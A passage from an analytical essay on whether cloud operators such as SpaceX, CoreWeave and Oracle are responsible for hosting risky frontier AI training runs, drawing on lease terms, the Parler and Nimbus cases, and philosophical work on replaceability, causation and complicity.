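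No published document is known to contain such a right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, pointed out the next day that it was not in the press release and that it was unclear whether it was in the contract. SpaceX has not filed the contract, so outsiders know only the terms that the two companies have chosen or been required to describe. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harming humanity, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. Musk's condition concerns what an AI does, so, read literally, it would not let SpaceX stop the training of a model that had not yet done anything.

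The terms that the companies have described changed several times within six months:

| Date (2026) | Who described the terms | Payment | When either side may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, in its first public prospectus | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | Not given | On 90 days' notice, after an initial 180 days |
| 12 June | SpaceX, in its final prospectus | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after an initial three months |
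| 26 October | Anthropic, in its own prospectus | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Willison (2026) reproduced the May passage from SpaceX's prospectus, and Cape Fear Advisors quote the June and October terms. Because Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice, the May terms committed it to only a small part of the deal's total. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, calculated that it could be held to at most about $3.8 billion. Press reports nevertheless treated the original deal as a three-year commitment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), for example, has the total in its headline, though it also mentions the 90-day exit.

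Musk gave a commercial reason for keeping the lease short. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that he had told Anthropic "we might need it back" if computing power became very scarce. He also promised a "reasonable off-ramp". He did not mention harm to humanity as a reason for the notice period, though SpaceX could give notice because of such harm, since neither side has to give a reason for leaving.

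The SEC's staff then asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement. A company must file even a routine contract if its business substantially depends on it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied on 1 June that its business did not substantially depend on Anthropic. It said that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that either side could leave on 90 days' notice without adverse contractual consequences.

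SpaceX had an interest in saying this, because it did not want to file the contract. But the reply would weaken any later claim that it couldn't afford to cut Anthropic off, since SpaceX said it could quickly fill the machines with other work.

The October terms make it harder for SpaceX to exit quickly. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could not use the notice clause to get the first machines back before about April, or the rest before about the end of May. If Anthropic began a dangerous run on them in December 2026, the run could easily finish before then. SpaceX would have no contractual way to stop it in time unless the unpublished clauses provide one, such as the right that Musk described.

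Ending the lease might not stop a training run. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the machines would mainly do inference for Claude's subscribers, and Anthropic used the first of them to raise its customers' usage limits. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, defines an "AI training cluster" as a system for both training and running models, so the term does not show which of the two a site is used for. If SpaceX took the machines back, Anthropic would probably have to serve users less generously or move other machines from training to inference. Moving machines would slow its training, but Anthropic would decide which run to delay.

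SpaceX's power over Anthropic may also be temporary. Cape Fear Advisors expect the SpaceX machines to be the first that Anthropic gives up as its cheaper long-term capacity arrives, and Anthropic has the same right to end the lease as SpaceX. If Anthropic is planning to leave, a threat to end the lease will give SpaceX much less leverage.

### Parler and Project Nimbus

Operators sometimes cut customers off for how they use the service. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that it would suspend Parler's account late the next day. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and concluded that Parler could not remove such posts quickly enough.

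Parler went offline and sued. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, and that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, a rival network, to shut it down. In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services* (2021), the federal judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler had not denied breaching the contract, and she found that a breach allowed Amazon to suspend or end the service immediately. She was ruling on an emergency request, so she had to decide only whether Parler was likely to win. Parler returned to the web with a smaller host in mid-February, after about five weeks offline, and dropped the federal case in March.

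Amazon had a clear rule, and anyone could read the evidence on Parler's own site. It also had very little money at stake, since its cloud division had taken in about $45 billion the year before. An operator that suspected a developer of training a dangerous model would probably have none of these advantages.

Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's contract with Google and Amazon, is at the other extreme. In 2021 the companies agreed to provide cloud services to Israeli ministries and the military in a deal worth about $1.2 billion. Israeli officials said at the time that they had written the terms to prevent the companies from shutting off services in response to a boycott. In October 2025 the Guardian, with *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, reported on those terms, citing leaked finance-ministry documents.

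According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not suspend or withdraw the Israeli government's access, even if the government breaks their usual terms of service. The government may use their services for almost anything Israeli law permits, but it may not infringe copyright or resell the technology. A company that cuts off access faces financial penalties and a lawsuit. Google had earlier maintained that Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. Both companies denied agreeing to evade any legal obligations, but their denials address a different allegation in the same report, about secretly warning Israel when foreign courts demanded its data.

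Microsoft was in a different position when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's services over Unit 8200. It had bid for Nimbus and lost, partly because it refused some of Israel's demands, according to the Guardian's sources. That refusal may have lost Microsoft a valuable contract and preserved its right to cut off services, which it used four years later.

As a cloud customer, a frontier developer looks much more like the Israeli government than like Parler. It spends enough to negotiate its own terms, and it will try to prevent an interruption because one would hurt it badly. The clause in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is less extreme than the reported Nimbus terms because it makes an exception for courts and regulators, but like those terms, it removes the operator's own discretion.

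No cloud operator appears to have stopped a frontier training run on safety grounds. OpenAI made its own decisions to pause in 2026, and Musk has not so far acted on his statement about harm to humanity. An operator could have intervened privately, for instance by asking a customer to delay a run, and confidentiality clauses would make this hard to discover. But on the public record, nobody has tested the right to stop a run for safety, either in practice or in court.

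### How much revenue one developer brings in

The cost of stopping depends on whether the operator only interrupts the service or loses the customer. If an operator suspended a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each rented at $3 an hour, and charged nothing for two weeks, it would lose about $100 million in revenue, plus any damages. Losing a developer for good could cost hundreds of times as much.

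SpaceX gives the clearest figure for the revenue at stake. In its filing for the third quarter of 2026, it attributes 34.5% of its revenue, about $5.0 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic, which has overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest client. The customer's share was 19.5% in the previous quarter and may rise again, since the full monthly fee starts only in December.

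For CoreWeave and Oracle, the available measure is each developer's share of contracted future revenue. By September 2025 CoreWeave had contracts with OpenAI worth about $22.4 billion, roughly 40% of the $55.6 billion its customers had promised. That share may have fallen since, as CoreWeave has added customers. In April 2026 it signed what its chief executive called a "multibillion-dollar contract" with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Although that contract makes CoreWeave less dependent on OpenAI, it ties more of the company's revenue to frontier AI.

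Oracle's exposure is greater. OpenAI's contract, worth about $300 billion, equaled about 57% of the $523 billion in future revenue that Oracle had under contract at the end of November 2025. Spread over the roughly five years originally reported, it would bring in $60 billion a year, more than the $57 billion Oracle's whole business took in during the year to May 2025.

The harm to an operator from losing a customer depends on the operator's finances as well as the customer's share of its contracts. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted future revenue from business customers, a larger share than CoreWeave's, but Microsoft's existing business is so large that it could survive the loss. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to build data centres, and its lenders rely on its contracts for repayment, so losing a customer of that size could threaten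 its survival.

Most of a data centre's costs also continue when it is idle, so an operator that loses a tenant loses the rent and saves little. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, estimated in May that SpaceX would receive $3 billion to $4 billion a year from Anthropic and that more than $2.5 billion of it would be cash profit. He reasoned that SpaceX had already built the site and had little left to pay for except electricity and staff. His revenue estimate proved far too low, but the reasoning holds.

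The cost then depends mostly on how quickly the operator can find another tenant. If SpaceX took two months to find new tenants for all the machines Anthropic rents, it would lose about $6.2 billion at the full rate. If demand remained as strong as SpaceX described in June, the gap might be much shorter. In October, however, Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres, and weaker rivals might struggle to pay $3.1 billion a month. CoreWeave is partly protected against this. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a $6.3 billion arrangement under which Nvidia must pay, until April 2032, for capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unfilled. That is a little over a quarter of the value of the OpenAI contracts, and it may not apply if CoreWeave emptied the machines on purpose.

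Some operators would lose more than fees if they cut a customer off. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns a large stake in Anthropic, so cutting Anthropic off would also damage that investment.

### A cost that the operator chose

Most people accept that someone's duty to prevent harm can depend on how much they would have to sacrifice. A passer-by should ruin a coat to save a drowning child, but perhaps doesn't have to face almost certain death. An operator can similarly argue that it should ask questions and perhaps pause a run, but has no moral duty to go bankrupt over a suspicion.

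A rough calculation shows how likely a disaster must be for stopping a run to be worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that the disaster would kill a million people and that stopping the run has a one in ten chance of averting it. If a life is worth $10 million, a little less than American regulators assume, the expected benefit of stopping is $1 trillion multiplied by the probability that the run would otherwise lead to the disaster. A two-week pause that costs $100 million is then worthwhile if that probability is at least one in 10,000, while a loss of $6.2 billion is worthwhile only if it is at least about one in 160.

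The calculation leaves out the developer's losses and the harm to its users, so the real thresholds would be higher. It also treats the operator as a bystander, although the operator supplies the machines that make the run possible. People will generally give up more to avoid taking part in a harm than to prevent one they have no part in. Even so, the greater the losses and harm from stopping a run, the stronger the evidence of danger an operator can reasonably demand before it acts.

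The operator is also partly responsible for how much it would lose by cutting the customer off. A haulage company that has agreed to a ruinous penalty for late deliveries can't use that penalty to justify sending out a lorry with faulty brakes. It accepted the penalty for profit, without the consent of the people on the road. Similarly, an operator that chooses to depend on one developer for most of its future income, and promises not to suspend it, has made a later suspension expensive for itself. It would be strange if this lowered its responsibility, because operators could then reduce their duties by signing worse contracts.

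An operator is less to blame than the haulier in the analogy for depending on a large customer. A haulier can choose many small customers, but a company that builds a gigawatt data centre may have only a handful of possible tenants, and lenders may not finance the building without a long commitment from one of them. Some dependence is therefore unavoidable. The losses would also fall on employees, lenders and other customers who had no say in the contract, and their interests still count in a crisis, even if the contract was foolish.

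Those interests may justify continuing to host a run when the evidence of danger is weak, but they do not excuse the decision the operator made when it signed the contract. Its fault is like that of the doctor in Holly Smith's example, who had not kept up with his journals. An operator that signed in 2026, after the developers' own public warnings, can hardly claim that a reason to stop was unforeseeable.

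CoreWeave could also have protected itself without giving up the customer. SpaceX asked for a short lease and got one, although it did so for commercial reasons and the notice period is too long to stop a run. A narrower clause might let the operator suspend a training cluster for two weeks after a confirmed escape while the developer kept paying rent. The operator would lose almost nothing by using the clause, and a developer that already pauses its own runs after an escape would give up relatively little by agreeing to it. CoreWeave's best reply is probably that OpenAI would have refused the clause and taken its business to another operator.

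## Whether it excuses an operator that another would step in

If OpenAI would have taken its business elsewhere, CoreWeave could argue that refusing the contract would have protected nobody. This is the no-difference argument: the claim that a contribution to a harm is not wrong, or is less wrong, because others would have made it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined it along with several similar arguments. In one example, a scientist thinks that nobody should develop chemical weapons but takes a job doing so, because someone else would take it otherwise. For a cloud operator, the argument runs as follows:

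1. If this operator refuses to host the run, another operator will host it.
2. The refusal therefore prevents no harm.
3. Hosting the run is wrong only if refusing would have prevented some harm.
4. Hosting the run is therefore not wrong.

Step 1 is a prediction about the market. Step 2 follows from step 1 only if the other operator would be just as quick and careful. Step 3 is a moral claim, and if it is false, an operator can do wrong by hosting a run that would have gone ahead anyway.

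People also excuse driving or not voting by saying that it makes no difference, but in those cases one person's contribution is tiny. An operator's cluster may do all the computing for a training run, and refusing may still change nothing because another cluster would have done it instead. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this pre-emption and argues that it needs a separate answer, since showing that small contributions matter doesn't show that replaceable ones do.

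### The chance that nobody steps in

A developer may need weeks to replace an operator, and it may fail. Take the earlier example of a run with one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people, which makes 100 expected deaths. If the operator refuses, there is an 80% chance that the developer finds another host after 30 days and a 20% chance that it gives up the run. Suppose also that the developer spends the 30 days improving its safeguards, which removes 5% of the risk. The refusal then saves, on average:

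100 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 24 lives

More generally, let *H* be the expected deaths from the run, *p* the probability that another operator steps in, and *d* the share of the risk that the delay removes:

lives saved = H × [(1 − p) + p × d]

The result is zero, as step 2 requires, only if replacement is certain and the delay does no good. In the example, 20 of the 24 lives come from the chance that nobody steps in. If that chance were 5% instead of 20%, the refusal would save about ten lives. *d* is little better than a guess, and it could be negative if the developer cut corners to make up for lost time.

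At $10 million a life, 24 lives are worth $240 million, about what a cluster of 100,000 accelerators earns in 33 days. Leaving aside the developer's losses, an operator that could find a new tenant within a month should therefore refuse, provided the new tenant's work is not equally dangerous. When machines are scarce, the no-difference argument is weakest because the developer would struggle to find another operator. Refusing also costs the operator least then, because it can easily find another tenant. When machines are plentiful, the argument is stronger and refusing costs more.

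A refusal can also change what other operators do. Glover describes "spirals", in which an act that seems to make no difference sets off further effects, as when each lost vote makes a weak party look less worth voting for. He also thought acts of moral independence reduce the social pressure on others to conform. If one operator's public refusal lowered the probability of replacement from 80% to 70%, the refusal in the example would save about 34 lives instead of 24.

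Sometimes several operators together supply a run with more machines than it needs. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) suggests how to think about such cases. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but each has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so buying one chicken increases his expected order by one chicken.

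Take a run that needs three equal clusters and has five, each from a different operator. One operator's withdrawal stops the run only if exactly two of the other four stay. If each of the four has a 90% chance of staying, independently of the rest, the probability of this is:

6 × 0.9² × 0.1² ≈ 4.9%

(There are six ways to choose which two of the four stay.) Withdrawing would therefore save about five of the 100 expected lives. If each of the others had only a 70% chance of staying, withdrawing would save about 26.

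Averages like these can mislead someone who has better information. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, discusses Mark Budolfson's objection that a person who knows about the spare stock in a supply chain may be confident that the next purchase won't trigger an order. Similarly, an operator that knew the other four had signed contracts they could not leave would have good reason to think its withdrawal would change nothing. But operators usually keep such terms confidential, so an operator that says its rivals would certainly step in may be claiming more than it knows.

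### When everyone has the same excuse

Suppose replacement is certain, so that each of five operators can truthfully say another would take the contract if it refused. If this is a complete excuse, none of them does wrong by hosting the run, however dangerous it is.

In Glover's best-known case against this kind of reasoning, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each steals one villager's plate of 100 baked beans. Later they return, and each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers again lose their whole lunch. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, Glover draws from this the principle that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm, even if nobody could detect his part of it.

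Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers who each turn up the current to a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concludes that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of one's own act, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Neither case quite fits an operator with rivals waiting, because each bandit takes beans that would otherwise have stayed on the plates. Suppose instead that a bandit takes a whole plate, and that another bandit behind him would take it if he didn't. Glover accepts that an act's consequences don't make it wrong if it truly makes no difference, so his principle gives no reason to condemn the first bandit. But few villagers would accept the excuse that someone else would have taken the plate.

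In a closer case from Parfit, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway, but on Parfit's view both act wrongly because together they kill him. The same reasoning applies if five operators each supply a cluster to a training run that needs only three. It is harder to apply when one operator supplies the whole run and four others would have done so if it had refused, because those four haven't done anything.

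Parfit also describes a rescue in which being replaceable does settle what someone should do. Four people are needed to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place at the lift. Parfit thinks you should save the ten. If being replaceable matters when choosing how to do good, it is hard to argue that it never matters when deciding whether to refuse to do harm.

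*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), also by Chappell, defends the strictest form of the no-difference argument: if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever you do, then refusing is an empty gesture and the fault lies with them. Chappell thinks a moral theory has a problem only if people can all follow it successfully and still cause a collective harm. But five operators who followed the no-difference argument could do that. Each would host the run because the others would, even if all five wished that nobody did. The operator that hosts the run also can't put all the fault on its rivals.

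Glover is not convinced by the reply "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how we describe the act. Nothing terrible would happen if every operator rented accelerators to AI developers with good safeguards, but it might if they all rented them to a developer that had repeatedly lost control of its models. The question is useful only once we have decided which facts about the customer matter.

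### Taking part in what others do

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), rejects step 3. He holds that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in it, however little difference their part makes. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that each crew could say the city would have burned without them. On his view, the crews were still responsible for the raid.

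An operator that reserves a cluster for a particular run intends to help the developer complete it. The operator doesn't intend a disaster, but the wrong is imposing the risk of one, and the developer does that partly through the training. If the operator knows that the run is risky and the precautions are poor, it knowingly takes part in that wrong. If it doesn't know about the danger, the case that it is complicit in Kutz's sense is weaker, though it may still be at fault for not asking.

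Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, doubts that participation alone can explain why someone is responsible. She imagines a villain who opens the locks on a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A passer-by jumps in to save him, and her body raises the water imperceptibly. It would be absurd to say that she took part in the drowning. Nefsky concludes that a contribution that could not possibly help the group's project doesn't make someone a participant in any sense that matters.

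But the run uses the host's machines for every step, so the host's contribution is not useless in this way. Another operator could have supplied the machines, but most work could also have been done by someone else.

Nefsky also separates two questions: why people should avoid acts that together cause a harm they could still prevent, and why anyone should refuse to be a cause of a harm that is inevitable. She doubts that the two need the same answer, and thinks people should have more or stronger reasons to act while the outcome is still open. For an operator, the outcome is usually open in the first weeks after a refusal. Once another host is certain to step in, refusing can no longer prevent the run, and the only reason left to refuse is the objection to taking part.

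### A less careful replacement

An operator can go further and argue that refusing would make things worse. Venkatesh uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams about George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is considering a job developing them. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job and may pursue more dangerous research than George would. Venkatesh points out that even if the job might go unfilled, the risk of more dangerous research could cancel out the benefit of refusing.

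The same could happen with a training run. If the new host had weak security, someone might steal the model. If it asked no questions, it might miss a faulty halt system that the first operator would have found. Let *m* be the share by which a less careful host increases the risk. The formula becomes:

lives saved = H × [(1 − p) + p × (d − m)]

In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of replacement and a 5% benefit from the delay, refusing does more harm than good if the new host makes the run more than 30% riskier. If the chance of replacement is 95%, that threshold falls to just over 10%. This defence gets stronger as replacement becomes more certain.

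An operator's best defence is that another would step in, but it works only for an operator that is more careful than its rivals. When an operator has promised never to suspend a customer for safety reasons and has asked nothing about the customer's safeguards, little would be lost if the customer moved to a worse host. All five operators may also believe that the other four are less careful, but at most one of them can be right. One test of an operator's sincerity is whether it would gladly lose the contract to a more careful rival.

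### Causes that were not needed

The no-difference argument resembles the ordinary legal test of causation, under which a defendant's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened "but for" that act. This test gives the wrong answer when there is more than one sufficient cause. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, then under the test neither fire caused the damage, because the other would have burned the house anyway.

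The lawyer Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", avoids this (*Once More into the Bramble Bush*, 2001). Under the test, an act was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without the act. Each of the merged fires counts as a cause, because it was enough to burn the house together with ordinary conditions such as oxygen and dry wood, and those conditions were not enough alone.

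The test also covers contributions too small to do the damage by themselves. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mill owners polluted a creek and ruined a property downstream. Each released only a trivial amount, but the court held that all of them had caused the injury. Wright reaches the same result by grouping each owner's discharge with just enough of the other discharges to do the damage.

We can do the same for the run with five clusters. Any three of them are enough, but two are not. Each cluster is therefore needed in any set of three it belongs to, so all five operators are causes of the run, although it could have gone ahead without any one of them.

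Suppose one operator hosts the whole run and a rival stands ready to replace it. Wright discusses a fire that reaches a house after another fire has already burned it down. The second fire would have been sufficient to destroy the house, but it did not cause the destruction, because there was no house left to burn. Similarly, the rival's cluster never ran the developer's program, so the conditions for it to produce the model were never complete. The operator that hosted the run is a cause, however many rivals were waiting.

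Wright separates this factual question from how far the law should hold someone liable. In *Causation, Contribution and the No Worse Off Limitation on Liability* (2022), he argues that courts often apply a separate limit on liability when the victim would have been no worse off without the wrong, and that people confuse this limit with the but-for test. On this view, an operator could be a cause of a disaster and still owe less because the disaster would have happened anyway.

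In *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies* (2011), an exchange on a legal mailing list, Wright wanted at least "clear and convincing" evidence that the harm would have happened anyway. Sandy Steel, another lawyer, noted that under English law a claimant can still succeed if another legal wrong would have caused the harm anyway. By analogy, an operator could not excuse itself by pointing to a rival that would have acted just as wrongly.

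### Putting a number on responsibility

Wright's test only establishes whether something was a cause. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one agent's choice. If the smallest such number is *k*, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

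In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter could have changed the result alone, so each one's degree of responsibility is 1.

For the run that needs three clusters and has five, two other operators would have to withdraw before one operator's choice became decisive. So *k* = 2, and each operator has a degree of 1/3. With four operators the degree would be 1/2, and with three it would be 1. The five degrees of 1/3 add up to 5/3, so they are not shares of the blame. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for this measure.

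Other formulas give different answers. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the original definition "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2^k as an alternative, which would give each operator 1/4. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, which divides a total among participants by how often each one's joining would decide the outcome if they joined in a random order. With five equal clusters, it would give each operator 1/5.

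The answer can change even more when one operator hosts the run and others are ready to step in. In a similar case from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy never misses, so his rock would have broken it a moment later. Suzy is the operator hosting the run, Billy is an operator ready to step in, and the broken bottle is the completed run.

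The simplest model includes only who is willing to supply the run. With one backup, the operator becomes decisive only if we make the backup unwilling, so *k* = 1 and the operator's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But the model also gives the backup a degree of 1/2, for a run it had nothing to do with.

A better model also includes who actually supplied the machines. If we hold fixed that the backup supplied none, the run would not have happened had the operator refused. The operator was decisive without any other change, so its degree of responsibility is 1, while the backup's is 0.

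Chockler and Halpern point out that this may be cheating. It imagines that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, yet his rock fails to hit the bottle, although we have assumed that he never misses. If we rule out that possibility, Suzy's degree falls back to 1/2. (Later in the paper they give her possible degrees as 0 or 1/2, apparently by mistake, since Suzy is plainly a cause.)

| Model | Operator with one backup | Operator with four backups | Each backup |
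|---|---|---|---|
| Records only who is willing | 1/2 | 1/5 | Same as the operator |
| Also records who supplied; a backup may fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Also records who supplied; a backup cannot fail | 1/2 | 1/5 | 0 |

With four willing backups, an operator's degree of responsibility is therefore either 1 or 1/5, depending on whether we may suppose that a backup fails to deliver. This supposition contradicts the story in the case of Billy's rock. It is quite realistic for a cloud operator over a few weeks, when a willing rival may have no suitable machines, but less so over several years.

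Halpern and Wright would also disagree about clusters of unequal size. Suppose a run needs 140,000 accelerators, one operator supplies 150,000 and another supplies 130,000. Halpern analyses a case with the same proportions, in which two firms discharge pollution. If the larger operator had to supply all of its machines or none, the smaller one is not a cause, because its choice could never have mattered. If the larger operator could instead have supplied 40,000, the smaller one is a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Wright would count the smaller operator as a cause either way, because its machines added to the total.

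Halpern considers this dependence on the model a strength, because it makes people argue about which description of the world is better. That is reasonable, but an operator's lawyers could also choose a model that gives a low number. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which matter for moral judgement. They also note that, under a standard principle of American injury law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

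They do allow for uncertainty through a "degree of blame", which is the average degree of responsibility across the situations an agent thinks possible. Suppose an operator believes there is an 80% chance that one reliable backup exists and a 20% chance that none does. If a reliable backup halves its degree, its degree of blame is:

0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

In the earlier example with the same 80% chance of replacement, refusing would have reduced the expected harm by only 24%. Being replaceable reduces an operator's blame much less than it reduces the good the operator could do by refusing, even by a measure that counts backups in the operator's favour.

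### Less reason to refuse, but much the same blame

Suppose two operators host equally dangerous runs for equally careless developers, with the same knowledge of them. One has a rival waiting to take over and the other doesn't, but neither knows whether it has one. The operator without a rival would achieve more by refusing. Yet both made the same choice for the same reasons, and it is hard to see why one should deserve less blame because of a competitor it didn't know about.

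The rival may matter if the operator knows about it. An operator might consider refusing, find that this would only move the run to another site, and stay to press for better safeguards. That shows more concern for the people at risk than ignoring them would. The operator is probably less to blame, but mainly because of its reasons and what it does with its position. An operator that thinks of its rivals only after being criticised does not deserve the same credit.

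How much it excuses an operator that another would step in also depends on the kind of wrong. A hired killer is hardly less guilty because his client could have hired someone else. But a cloud operator is usually running a lawful business that may carry a small chance of disaster, and it may lose a great deal by refusing the work. It is more reasonable in that case to consider that refusing would achieve nothing.

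Premise 5 in the argument about operators is that being replaceable reduces a firm's responsibility. This is therefore largely right about the duty to refuse, which rests mainly on what a refusal would prevent and so weakens as replacement becomes quicker and more certain. But it is largely wrong about blame for taking part, because that rests mainly on what the operator knew and chose to do, which a willing rival does not change.

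The no-difference argument also doesn't excuse an operator that hosts a run carelessly. Once the operator has the contract, a rival can't question the developer or test the halt system on its behalf. If a rival would not have done these things, an operator that does them makes a difference it could not have made by refusing the contract.

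## Whether the cloud operator is the most responsible link

An operator can be to blame for hosting a run even if a rival was ready to host it instead, but being to blame doesn't by itself make the operator more responsible than the firms that made its chips. To compare them, we need a standard for when one contribution to someone else's wrong is worse than another, and *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) provides a detailed one.

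### What makes a contribution worse

Lepora and Goodin consider a firm complicit if it voluntarily contributes to a wrong and knows, or could and should have known, that it is contributing and that the thing is wrong. The firm doesn't have to want the wrong to happen, so they reject Kutz's view that complicity means intentionally doing one's part in a joint project. In their example, the United States lends ships to Britain, which is at war, and so contributes to the war effort without joining the war. Renting out a cluster is the same kind of help, so an operator can't avoid blame by saying that the run was the developer's project. But complicity only means that the firm has "a case to answer", and it may have good reasons for what it did.

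How much blame a complicit firm deserves depends on four factors: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the firm is for its own act, how much the act contributes, and how far the firm shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, combines them as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The responsibility factor covers whether the firm acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing, and knew that what it contributed to was wrong. If the firm did not act voluntarily, or lacked either kind of knowledge through no fault of its own, the factor is zero and so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame for it.

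Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is more useful for its structure than for arithmetic. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* applies the factors to fertility medicine and turns them into a series of questions.

The formula is simpler when we compare the suppliers of a single run. The wrong is the same for all of them, so its badness does not affect their ranking. Neither the suppliers nor the developer wants a catastrophe. An operator may share the developer's aim of finishing the run, especially if it owns part of the developer, but that aim is wrongful only if it includes putting other people at risk to finish the run. If we leave shared purpose aside, the ranking depends on responsibility multiplied by contribution.

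Suppose the operator scores 0.8 for responsibility, because it knows the customer and the run, and 0.3 for contribution, because the developer can replace it. Suppose the chip designer scores 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying the two gives the operator 0.24 and the chip designer 0.20. But if learning more about who was using its chips raised the chip designer's responsibility to 0.5, its total would be 0.25, above the operator's. This example is invented, but it illustrates how the order can depend on a modest change in what one firm knows.

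Several things determine the size of a contribution. One is centrality, which Lepora and Goodin define by considering all the ways the wrong might happen and weighting each by its probability:

centrality = probability of the ways that need this contribution ÷ probability of all the ways

A contribution with a centrality of 1 is essential. If there is an 80% chance that another operator would host the run instead, the first operator's centrality is 0.2. If the outcome we care about is the run finishing on schedule, and no other operator could take over in time, the first operator's centrality is 1.

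Proximity means closeness in the chain of causes, not physical distance. A contribution is remote if many choices and chance events lie between it and the wrong, because it is then less certain to lead there. Experiments in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* suggest that most people reason in a similar way. Participants judged the person nearer the outcome more harshly than the person further back, and judged both more leniently when another contributing cause came afterwards. But they hardly blamed the victim, whose act came last, so acting last is not enough to attract blame. These findings describe how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should.

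Contributions that cannot be undone count for more, because they can lock in the steps that follow. A chip designer's contribution is harder to undo than an operator's, since Nvidia can't normally take back a chip it has delivered, whereas an operator can withdraw its machines at any time. The operator's power to stop makes its contribution so far a little less serious, even though it also gives the operator a duty to act. This advantage shrinks as training proceeds, because an operator cannot undo the training that a copied checkpoint already contains.

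Lepora and Goodin also consider who made the plan and how closely the others adapt to it. The developer plans the run, and its suppliers mostly follow specifications. That doesn't absolve them, just as a scientist paid to do purely technical work on a nuclear bomb is still complicit in building it. An operator that repairs machines and moves work around while the run continues is more involved than a factory that fills an order.

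### Five firms compared

The table applies these factors to a lawful developer's run on a dedicated cluster of Nvidia chips. All five firms act voluntarily and have heard the public warnings about frontier AI.

| Firm | What it knows of the run | How far a run in progress depends on it | How hard it is to replace over ten years | Firms that must still act before the model exists | Whether it can withdraw its help | Whether it shares the aim of finishing the run |
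|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Almost everything anyone knows | Completely | Other developers may train similar models | None | Yes, and it can delete the model | Yes |
| Cloud operator | Customer, dates and size | Completely, until the developer moves | Easiest of the suppliers | One | Yes, for the days that remain | Yes, for the fee and sometimes as a shareholder |
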